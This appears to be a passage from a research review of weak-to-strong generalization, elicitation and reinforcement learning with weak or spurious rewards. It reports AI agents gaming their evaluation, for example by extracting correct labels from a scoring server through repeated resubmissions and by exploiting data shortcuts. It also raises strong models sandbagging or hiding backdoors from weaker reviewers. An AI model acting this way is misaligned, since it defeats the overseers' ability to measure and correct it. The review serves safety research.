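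The researchers compared ordinary training with training that also rewarded the property, first for the supervisor alone and then for both the supervisor and the student. In the table, "yes" means that the student did better than its supervisor on the property and the ceiling model did better than the student.

| Models trained for the property | Fairness | Unfamiliar style | Altered text | Privacy |
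|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no | yes | yes | no |
| Supervisor only | no | yes | no | no |
| Both | yes | yes | yes | no |

Robustness often improved without special training, which makes sense because it is a form of accuracy on harder inputs. Fairness did not improve without such training. A student trained by a fair supervisor was fairer than one trained by an ordinary supervisor, but it became fairer than its own supervisor only when its training also penalized unfairness. This improvement doesn't come from weak labels alone, because a developer would have to know which property to train for and how to measure it.

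Privacy, by contrast, was worse in the student than in the supervisor. When neither model was trained for privacy, an attacker could extract 18% of the tested text from the supervisor and 45% from the student. Training the supervisor for privacy lowered these figures to 14% and 44%. Training the student for privacy as well lowered its rate to 26%, still nearly twice the supervisor's. Larger models memorize more, so the capability that lets a student beat its supervisor on the task also makes it leak more. Even the ceiling model was no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap to recover and PGR is meaningless for privacy.

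These models are tiny, and the properties are modest compared with the dangers discussed in the 2023 paper. But the experiment measures performance separately from a safety-relevant property, and the two did not reliably improve together.

### Three challenges for elicitation

The supervisors in these experiments had learned from correct labels, so the labels they produced at least reflected the intended task. With less trustworthy labels, or none, a developer has to hope that training brings out the right concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test whether it does, both for unsupervised elicitation, which uses no external labels, and for easy-to-hard generalization.

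They argue that the usual benchmarks make such methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth tends to be the most prominent feature of the data, about half of the examples are true, and the model can give every question a definite answer. Each of the three challenges removes one of these advantages.

The methods all used Llama 3.1 base models with 8 or 70 billion parameters to give each statement a truth score. They could use unlabelled examples of the target task and labelled examples of a much easier one. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, and those labels are included in its next prompt, over several rounds. Other methods fit a linear probe to the model's activations on each statement followed by "yes" and by "no". CCS finds a direction along which the two sets of activations give confident, opposite answers. PCA uses the direction along which the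 difference between the two sets varies most. The easy-to-hard probe is trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

Canavan and colleagues also tried to improve on these methods in two ways. The first was ensembling, which combines the scores of 128 or 256 different probes. Even if the most prominent feature is the wrong one, some of the probes may track the truth. The second was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, for instance by training a single probe on both the CCS objective and the labelled easy examples. They hoped the unsupervised part would find concepts that are prominent in the target data and the easy labels would rule out those unrelated to truth. Some ensembles used both ideas by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

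#### A feature more prominent than truth

In the first challenge, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a grade-school math problem was better, where one was correct and the other incorrect. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

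In the 2023 experiments, stating the supervisor's verdict in the prompt nearly eliminated the students' gains, but the training labels rewarded agreement with that verdict. In the present experiments, the methods tended to pick out the professor's opinion even though nothing rewarded agreement with it, apparently because it was prominent in the model's representations.

Canavan and colleagues found the same problem in more natural data. When the prompt asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, most methods still sorted them by political leaning. Only the ensembles of PCA probes avoided this. When the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. No method handled both datasets. A safety filter with this fault might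 flag rude comments and let through polite but dangerous answers.

#### Danger that is rare

Malicious behaviour is usually uncommon, so a developer may have few examples of it or none. The second challenge used sequences of ten computer commands that an AI agent issued while supposedly doing a system administrator's job. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones in a separate test set.

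When all or nearly all of the training examples were safe, no method that used them had a ROC AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The easy-to-hard probe does not use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one, for which CCS had reached 0.75 on balanced data. Detecting malware with a probe that learned from comparisons of numbers is impressive generalization, but a developer without ground truth could not have known which model it would work on.

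Imbalance did not always lower performance. On the math problems, CCS and PCA did as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, adds that performance on the commands was already low with balanced data and attributes this to misleading features such as answer length, so the first challenge was present here too.

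Rare dangers would also be a problem for the confidence loss from 2023. In its original form, that method turns half of the student's predictions in each batch into a firm "yes". If only one sequence in a batch of 100 is malicious, the method would reinforce the label "malicious" for 50 sequences, at least 49 of which are safe. *Generalizing Trust* sets the threshold for a "yes" according to how common each class is in the dataset, but a developer looking for unknown attacks may not know how common they are.

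#### Questions without a right answer

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political claims that are matters of value, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political claims in between. To measure this, they calculated the share of the total variation in scores that came from the math solutions. This share approaches 100% when the political scores cluster in the middle and is 50% when both sets of scores have the same distribution.

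Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with a ROC AUC above 0.8, but none reached 60% on the measure of relative confidence. According to the summary, bootstrapped prompting ended up treating all the politically liberal answers as correct. A judge like this, used as a reward model, could push an assistant toward one side of a political dispute without anyone intending it. Some unsupervised methods had only learned to tell math from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture of math and politics is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the two caused some of the failures.

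#### How far the results carry over

Ensembling and the combined methods sometimes did better than the others, but no technique performed reliably on any of the three challenges. The study did not test weak-to-strong training or any other method that finetunes the model, so it does not show that a weakly supervised student would fail in the same way. Weak labels provide information that these methods lacked, and labels that follow the facts even roughly could steer a student away from judging statements by their politics. This would fail if the supervisor's own mistakes also followed politics or a professor's opinion, as human supervisors' mistakes may well do.

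The researchers' broader warning also applies to weak-to-strong training. They could see these failures because they had the correct labels. In their example, a developer uses a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. The developer would have no correct labels from the actual task, and the method might appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

### Knowing what is safe and acting on it

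Even a student that overcame all three challenges would only have shown that it can answer questions about safety, not that it behaves safely. A model that reliably recognizes back doors could use the same knowledge to write one that a weaker reviewer would miss. A strong model might also withhold its ability or make mistakes its supervisor cannot see. Exploratory tests in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) found that the strong model made some confident errors where its supervisor was uncertain.

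How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the judgement. If the student filters out another model's dangerous outputs, it may need to do little more than recognize danger. The system becomes safer even though neither model's behaviour has changed. If the student is used as an oracle, its answers make a difference only if people act on them. Using the student as a reward model is the most direct way to turn its knowledge into behaviour, since reinforcement learning trains the assistant to do what the student rates highly. But the assistant may also learn to exploit the student's mistakes.

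A good test score offers little protection. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of an assistant's responses is harmful but gets a higher score from the reward model than any safe response. A test on a few hundred ordinary responses would probably miss the problem. But if the assistant writes 1,000 responses and submits the one with the highest score, the chance that it submits a harmful one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Reinforcement learning searches differently, but it also favours responses that the reward model overrates. PGR is an average over a fixed set of examples, so it doesn't reveal this risk.

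In the closest existing test, Wen and colleagues trained a Claude assistant with a reward model that used no human labels. The assistant did somewhat better on safety than one trained with human labels. Unlike the classification experiments, this test gives evidence about how a model behaves after optimization. But the labels came from the model's own consistency instead of a weak supervisor, and the reward model that scored the assistants may share some blind spots with the one used in training.

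For recovered performance to count as a safety property, the student must have learned the intended concept, not just something correlated with it in the test data. Its judgement must remain accurate when another model is trained to score well on it, and that training must make the other model less harmful. An experiment could check all of this by training three assistants, using the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model respectively as reward models, and then counting harmful actions in situations unlike the training data. If the assistants acted harmfully in 10%, 6% and 2% of cases, the usual formula would give a PGR of (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), or 0.5. This PGR would measure how much of the reduction in harm achieved with the ceiling model was also achieved with the weakly supervised student.

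## Using weak or missing labels to train more capable models

A method that uses weak labels to train a better reward model might also train a model that is better at mathematics, without involving any judgement about safety. Burns and colleagues hoped that success would be useful with current models, but described their own methods as proofs of concept, not "practical solutions we recommend deploying today". Other researchers have since used the idea to improve general performance, mostly in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one.

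Their papers often describe going beyond human supervision or human data, which can mean that a model becomes more accurate than the labels it trained on, that it outperforms people, or that it gains an ability that no prompt could have drawn out before. Each can happen without the others. For example, a student model whose supervisor solves a quarter of a set of school problems can easily be more accurate than its labels, yet still do worse than a good pupil and use only what it learned in pretraining.

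### Learning to reason from a weaker model's solutions

Most of the 2023 tasks required a yes-or-no answer or a single chess move. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) instead had models write out solutions to math problems. The confidence loss from 2023 does not extend naturally to such tasks, because it needs a fixed set of possible labels.

The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, a harder dataset of competition problems. A small model trained on half of the training problems with correct solutions. The strong model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, received only the questions from the other half. Naively finetuning the strong model on the small model's solutions worked badly. With Google's Gemma 2B as the small model, the strong model scored 29.0% on GSM8K, compared with Gemma's 25.2%. On MATH, it scored 10.0%, below Gemma's 11.6%.

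Yang and colleagues therefore had the strong model help choose its own training data:

1. The weak model writes a solution to each question.
2. The strong model writes its own, with four of the weak model's solutions in its prompt as examples.
3. The procedure keeps the questions on which the two final answers agree, and the strong model trains on those solutions.
4. The improved model then answers every question several times. If one answer comes up often enough, the procedure treats it as correct.
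5. It pairs a solution that reaches this answer with one that does not, always taking one of the two from the weak model. The strong model trains to prefer the solution with the favoured answer.

| GSM8K, with Gemma 2B as supervisor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 25.2% |
| Strong model, naive finetuning | 29.0% |
| Strong model, four weak solutions in the prompt, no training | 56.5% |
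| Strong model after step 3 (version used for steps 4 and 5) | 56.0% |
| Strong model after step 5 | 64.5% |

The final student is far more accurate than its labels, but prompting the strong model with four of the weak model's unchecked solutions accounts for 31 of the 39 points separating it from its supervisor. With four better-chosen solutions, prompting alone reached 64.1%. The strong model evidently had most of this ability already, and naive finetuning on thousands of weak solutions hid it. When Yang and colleagues tried the newer Llama 3 70B, prompting brought out so much of its ability on both datasets that finetuning added little or made results worse.

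The weak model's solutions still helped. In a test with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, preference training raised accuracy by 3.6 points when the pairs included the weak model's solutions, but lowered it by 0.2 points when both solutions in each pair came from the strong model. A weak model's mistakes can apparently serve as useful examples of what to avoid.

On the hardest MATH problems, levels 4 and 5 out of 5, the final student beat the strong ceiling, which would put its performance gap recovered above 1. But the ceiling was probably too low. The ceiling model trained only on the correct solutions, without preference training, and MATH's solutions tend to skip steps, which makes them hard to imitate.

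For a test closer to the future case, Yang and colleagues used OlympicArena, a harder set of problems for which they had training questions but no solutions. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B supervised Llama 3 70B. The supervisor scored 11.8%, a naively finetuned student 12.5% and the final student 15.7%. The test had only 313 questions, so the final student answered just 12 more correctly than its supervisor, and some of that gain could be luck.

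### A grader trained on easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people can label easy problems correctly but cannot label hard ones. In the 2023 chess experiment, finetuning on easy puzzles did not improve play on the hardest ones. Sun and colleagues expected a grader to generalize further than a solver, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

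The experiments used Llemma, a family of open models for mathematics, and counted levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark as easy. The models trained on solutions to the easy problems but had only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Reward models graded each step of a solution, the final answer or both.

One way to use such a grader is weighted voting, in which the solver generates many solutions to a problem, the grader's scores are added up for each answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. Simple majority voting over 256 solutions had given at most 46.0% for models of that size trained on easy problems. This comparison is loose because the numbers of solutions differ, but Sun and colleagues also compared the two kinds of voting at equal numbers and found that the grader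 helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. Graders also helped with code. When a grader trained on introductory programming problems picked the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model, the chosen programs fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for the model's single best guess.

The other use is reinforcement learning, which trains the solver to write solutions that the grader scores highly. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model with two sources of training solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath.

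| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K: finetuning on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K: the same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| MetaMath: finetuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath: the same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath: finetuning on all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

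Sun and colleagues emphasize that the 34.0% beats models trained on correct solutions to problems at every difficulty level, including an earlier reinforcement learning result of 33.0%. However, most of the improvement is on easy problems, for which the models had correct answers. On hard problems, reinforcement learning added 2.7 points with PRM800K and 1.1 points (about three of roughly 260 problems) with MetaMath. Training on hard questions also did not reliably help. With MetaMath, a different training algorithm reached the same 16.0% on hard problems when it used only easy questions, but 10.7% when it also used hard ones. The voting results are therefore better evidence than the reinforcement learning results that a grader can be useful on problems harder than those in its labeled data.

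The training solutions also complicate the claim of limited human supervision. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, and ChatGPT wrote those in MetaMath, as stand-ins for human demonstrations. Both models were much stronger than Llemma, so Llemma may have learned new methods from their solutions.

### Weak teachers for leading models

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. The strongest model has no stronger teacher, so *SwS* (2025) proposes using a weaker teacher. SwS is a training method that finds the kinds of problems a model gets wrong and generates similar ones. In one experiment, a specialized math model supplied the answers, though it was weaker than the student overall and might have been better only in some areas.

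Wrong answers from the teacher could ruin the training that follows, so the student first attempts each new problem to measure its difficulty. It rarely arrives at the same wrong answer as the teacher, so a mislabelled problem tends to look too hard and is removed. The student improved further after training on the remaining problems. This is a practical way to exceed the accuracy of the labels, though some of the gain may come from teaching rather than elicitation.

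Weak labels can also train reward models. *DuaShepherd* (2025) scores each step of a math solution by multiplying the outputs of two reward models. Using these combined scores to pick the best of several solutions on MATH-500 gave 49.8% accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels made this way reached 56.2%, and also outperformed the 7-billion-parameter reward models. The paper compares this to weak-to-strong generalization, with the multiplication rule as the weak supervisor. The larger model started out better at mathematics, so the result is consistent with elicitation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

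In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) study tasks that require a series of actions rather than a single answer. The strong model trains on a weak model's action sequences, including failed attempts. The method arranges these sequences in a tree so that a search procedure can compare different continuations. They report substantial improvements in reasoning and decision-making. As in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the strong model learns from the weak model's failures instead of only imitating its successes.

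All of these are research experiments, as was Wen and colleagues' production-scale trial with a Claude assistant.

### Rewards with no information about the answer

The method developers have publicly described for training their reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a solution, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's o1 as one of the first large-scale uses of RLVR and DeepSeek-R1 as the first model with public weights to match o1. Someone must supply the correct answers or tests but doesn't have to judge the model's responses.

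*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much those correct answers matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular open model for mathematics, with several different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
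| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |
| A random half of all responses | 21.4 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Every label was false, yet the model's accuracy rose to about 73%. In one sense, this is an extreme case of a student doing better than its labels. But a large gain after training on weak labels may have little to do with the labels' content. Experimenters who use reinforcement learning on weak labels should therefore run the same training with random rewards, and count only the difference between the two results as an effect of the supervision.

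Rewards that improved Qwen models usually had no effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues link this to the fact that Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in Python code, which it cannot run. Its solutions were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to about 90% or more. Prompts that encouraged code also improved accuracy, which suggests that the training helped mainly by making the model use code more often.

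An even simpler change, using a prompt unrelated to mathematics, had nearly the same effect. In a post called *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers report that this prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the starting scores in this and several similar papers, comparing those scores with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. If a different prompt produces most of the gain, the model could already do the task and the starting score was too low.

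### Contamination, clipping and prior ability

It is still unclear how a random reward can improve anything. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to the training algorithm, GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

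Training raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But GRPO clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, typically 20%, in the direction training favours, it stops pushing the probability further.

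Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token has a probability of 0.9, clipping stops downward updates at 0.72 but never stops upward ones, because the upper limit of 1.08 is above any possible probability. If a token has a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can stop updates in both directions. On balance, random rewards make the model's most likely choices even more likely. This helps only if those choices were good, as writing code was for Qwen2.5-Math.

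*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the test had leaked into the model's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Given 80% of each question, the Qwen model also gave the correct final answer to 63.8% of the problems.

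Newer problems partly support this explanation. The 2025 questions from AIME, an annual mathematics competition, are newer than the training data of all the models in the original *Spurious Rewards* experiments. On the 2024 questions, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and rewards based on correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 questions, rewards based on correct answers did clearly better than the others, which changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

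Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports such gains in models outside the Qwen family, and according to *Checking the Checkers*, it finds the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* says that clipping makes a model's outputs less varied and more confident, which is not enough by itself to improve accuracy, and that stronger models benefit more from random rewards. The paper also notes that its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That does not show whether the model had seen the test questions, and the paper acknowledges that Qwen's own technical report allows for some contamination.

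*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to test for dormant capability. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve the math problem. The two conditions had sharply different effects on its accuracy, although neither the rewards nor the strings contained any mathematics. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. When two models trained on identical responses and rewards, one changed more than the other, so the effect of training also depends on what a model has already learned.

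*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. All the proposed explanations attribute the gain to something the model already had before training. None supports the idea that a model learned new mathematics from random rewards, and Shao and colleagues now write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

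### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Correct rewards do carry information, so they could in principle teach a model something new. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This measure captures abilities that a model shows only rarely. If a model has a 1 in 50 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.98^256).

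They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and often overtook them. The table shows results from one such training run of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and on MATH-500.

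| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy on Omni-MATH, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. The trained model's less varied answers explain only part of this narrowing, because the base model stayed ahead even when the researchers raised the randomness of the trained model's outputs to match the base model's.

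With so many attempts, a model might reach correct answers by luck. To check, they read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning, and on AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

The evidence is less uniform than their summary, in which base models consistently overtake trained ones. On MATH-500, models trained with each of the six algorithms they compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at 256 attempts. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one the base model did not. Contamination could also have raised the base models' scores on older tests, at least for the Qwen models, though the Llama 3.1 base model also overtook its trained version in mathematics.

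Others have disputed the conclusion. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can reason about, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues instead that reinforcement learning constrains language models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would push a model past its base. Their experiments used open models of up to 32 billion parameters and the training methods of early 2025, so the results do not set a limit for later methods.

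Even on their account, RLVR can make a large practical difference. Someone with 256 solutions and no answer key cannot tell which solution is right, so a model that usually succeeds on the first attempt is far more useful than one that succeeds somewhere among hundreds. RLVR therefore works well as a way to increase capability through elicitation, but it needs correct answers to decide which solutions to reward.

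Yue and colleagues found clearer evidence of added ability when a model learned from a stronger teacher. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tested. However, the new reasoning came from a more capable model, and a developer at the frontier has no such model to learn from.

Reinforcement learning has produced systems that surpass human players at games, including AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch. Yue and colleagues suggest that this is harder in language because there are vastly more possible responses than moves in Go. A language model has to rely on its pretraining to produce anything sensible, which keeps it close to what it already does. This is partly because, in GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its responses are wrong, since every reward then equals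 the group's average.

In Go, the reward also stays accurate however strong the system becomes, because the rules determine the winner correctly even when both players are better than any person. In the case that weak-to-strong research is about, the weak supervisor's labels become less reliable as the questions get harder, and the harder questions are the ones on which a superhuman model would need guidance.

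## AI systems that search for better weak-to-strong methods

Researchers have developed most weak-to-strong methods by trying a few ideas by hand. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents did this work, aiming to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97. Preference data had given the worst results in 2023, so nearly complete recovery on such data would be a large advance.

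### Nine agents and a score

Wen and colleagues gave the agents the same task as the two researchers, which was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat was the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base the strong student.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and they had five days to work. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace where it could write code and train models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and could build on one another's code. The sandboxes contained no correct labels, so an agent tested an idea by sending its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. There was no limit on submissions. Together the agents worked for about 800 hours and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

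Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar approaches, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In preliminary runs, agents that had to follow a fixed research procedure did worse, because they ran full experiments before testing the hypothesis behind an idea.

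The comparison with people is uneven because the two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. The experiment shows that a large, cheap search can find much better methods than a week of expert tuning, but not whether the agents or the researchers would do better with equal time and freedom.

### How the winning methods work

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

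| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with random search | 0.93 | Favour weak labels that match a probe of the strong model, then make the student's answers more consistent |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Estimate where the supervisor is likely to be wrong and correct its labels |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representations |
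| Confidence curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels that the student has trouble learning |

The first method combines the weak labels with the strong model's own sense of which response is better:

1. The strong model reads every pair of responses twice, in both orders. A CCS probe, the unsupervised kind that relies on logical consistency, finds a direction in the model's activations along which swapping the responses reverses the verdict.
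2. The probe cannot tell which end of that direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.
3. An example counts for more in training if the probe and the supervisor agree on it and at least one of them is confident. It counts for very little if they disagree, since one of them must be wrong.
4. The student makes one training pass over examples drawn in these proportions, with the weak labels as targets.
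5. The method then tries small random changes to the student's parameters and moves them in the directions that make its answers more confident and consistent. This step uses 200 training examples at a time, without labels.
6. The method trains 16 students from different random seeds and averages their answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

In step 5, the score for each pair is:

score = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

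Here p₁ is the student's probability that the first response is better, and p₂ is the same probability after the two responses swap places. Suppose the student gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first, and gives response B a probability of 0.1 when B comes first. These answers agree, so the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The search can therefore remove a bias toward the first response without labels.

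Much of this method is unsupervised elicitation, and it has the same weakness as other unsupervised elicitation. A student that always preferred the longer response would be consistent when the order of the responses changed, so step 5 would not correct it. Only the weak labels could correct this, and they would not if the supervisor also favoured long responses.

The posterior-label method starts by asking the strong base model which response is better, using several prompts and both orders. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of examples, based on the supervisor's confidence and on how steady the base model's answers are, among other signs. Bayes' rule combines the two sources. Suppose the base model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B, and the supervisor is right about 60% of the time on such examples. The chance that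 A is better is then:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The new label favours A, although the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time on such examples, the result would be 0.31, and the label would still favour B. The student trains on the new labels after a further adjustment for uncertainty. The student's predictions then replace the base model's in a new estimate of the supervisor's reliability, and the cycle runs twice.

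Overlap density, which Wen and colleagues give as an example of the agents' "alien" ideas, partly resembles earlier work. Part of the method checks whether an example's neighbours in the strong model's representations have the same label, and Lang and colleagues had already used neighbouring examples to explain weak-to-strong gains. The confidence curriculum is even more familiar. It mainly adds a second, gentler phase on the full dataset to training on confident labels only, which was one of the four methods the human researchers tuned. It is surprising that PGR rose from 0.23 or less to 0.68 with such a small change. The second phase may account for the whole gain, but some of it may come from how the agents used the test set.

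### Gaming the evaluation

The agents also raised their scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, sometimes by using shortcuts in the data. On a task of checking math solutions, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On a similar task with code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also wrote and ran tests on the code, which gave them the answers without the supervisor or the student.

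Other agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question at a time and resubmitting. If PGR rose, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions prevented such tricks only when the cap was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

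Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that exploited the set-up, so these tricks should not account for the 0.97. Luck is harder to rule out. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random seeds, picked the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Choosing the best of many honest submissions creates a milder version of the same problem. If a method's true PGR is 0.90 and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 independent submissions would score about 0.975 on average. Such selection could make a very good result look nearly perfect, but it is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23.

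The students trained without correct labels, but the agents chose among methods by their PGR, which the server calculated from ground truth. A developer supervising a superhuman model would lack ground truth, so they would have to find a method on other tasks and hope that it transferred. How well the methods transfer therefore matters more than whether the best score was 0.97 or 0.90.

### Transfer to new tasks and a production model

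Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and applied them to the math and code tasks. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic gives the results:

| Method found on chat data | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | Made performance worse |

The best method scored 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The second method depended heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, and those guesses were much less accurate for code than for math.

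The math result is impressive, though the math task is easier to game than the chat task. Methods that exploited patterns in the math and code data also did well on test questions chosen to differ from the training data, so a high PGR on these tasks does not prove that a student learned from its supervisor. However, the agents developed the method behind the math result on chat data, so they probably did not build it around a shortcut in the math data.

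The test on a production model went worse. The researchers applied only one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues identify it as the posterior-label method, whose PGR was 0.78. The Decoder's press report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, follows Anthropic's description and emphasizes that the effect vanished in production. The agents' higher-scoring methods remain untested on a production model.

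Wen and colleagues blame the strong model's weak preferences. They asked the base model to answer with a single letter, A or B, and it barely favoured one over the other. With such answers, the posterior-label method can do little to correct the supervisor's labels. In the example above, if the base model had given A a 50% chance instead of 80%, Bayes' rule would have given B a 60% chance of being better, so the supervisor's choice of B would have stood whether or not it was right.

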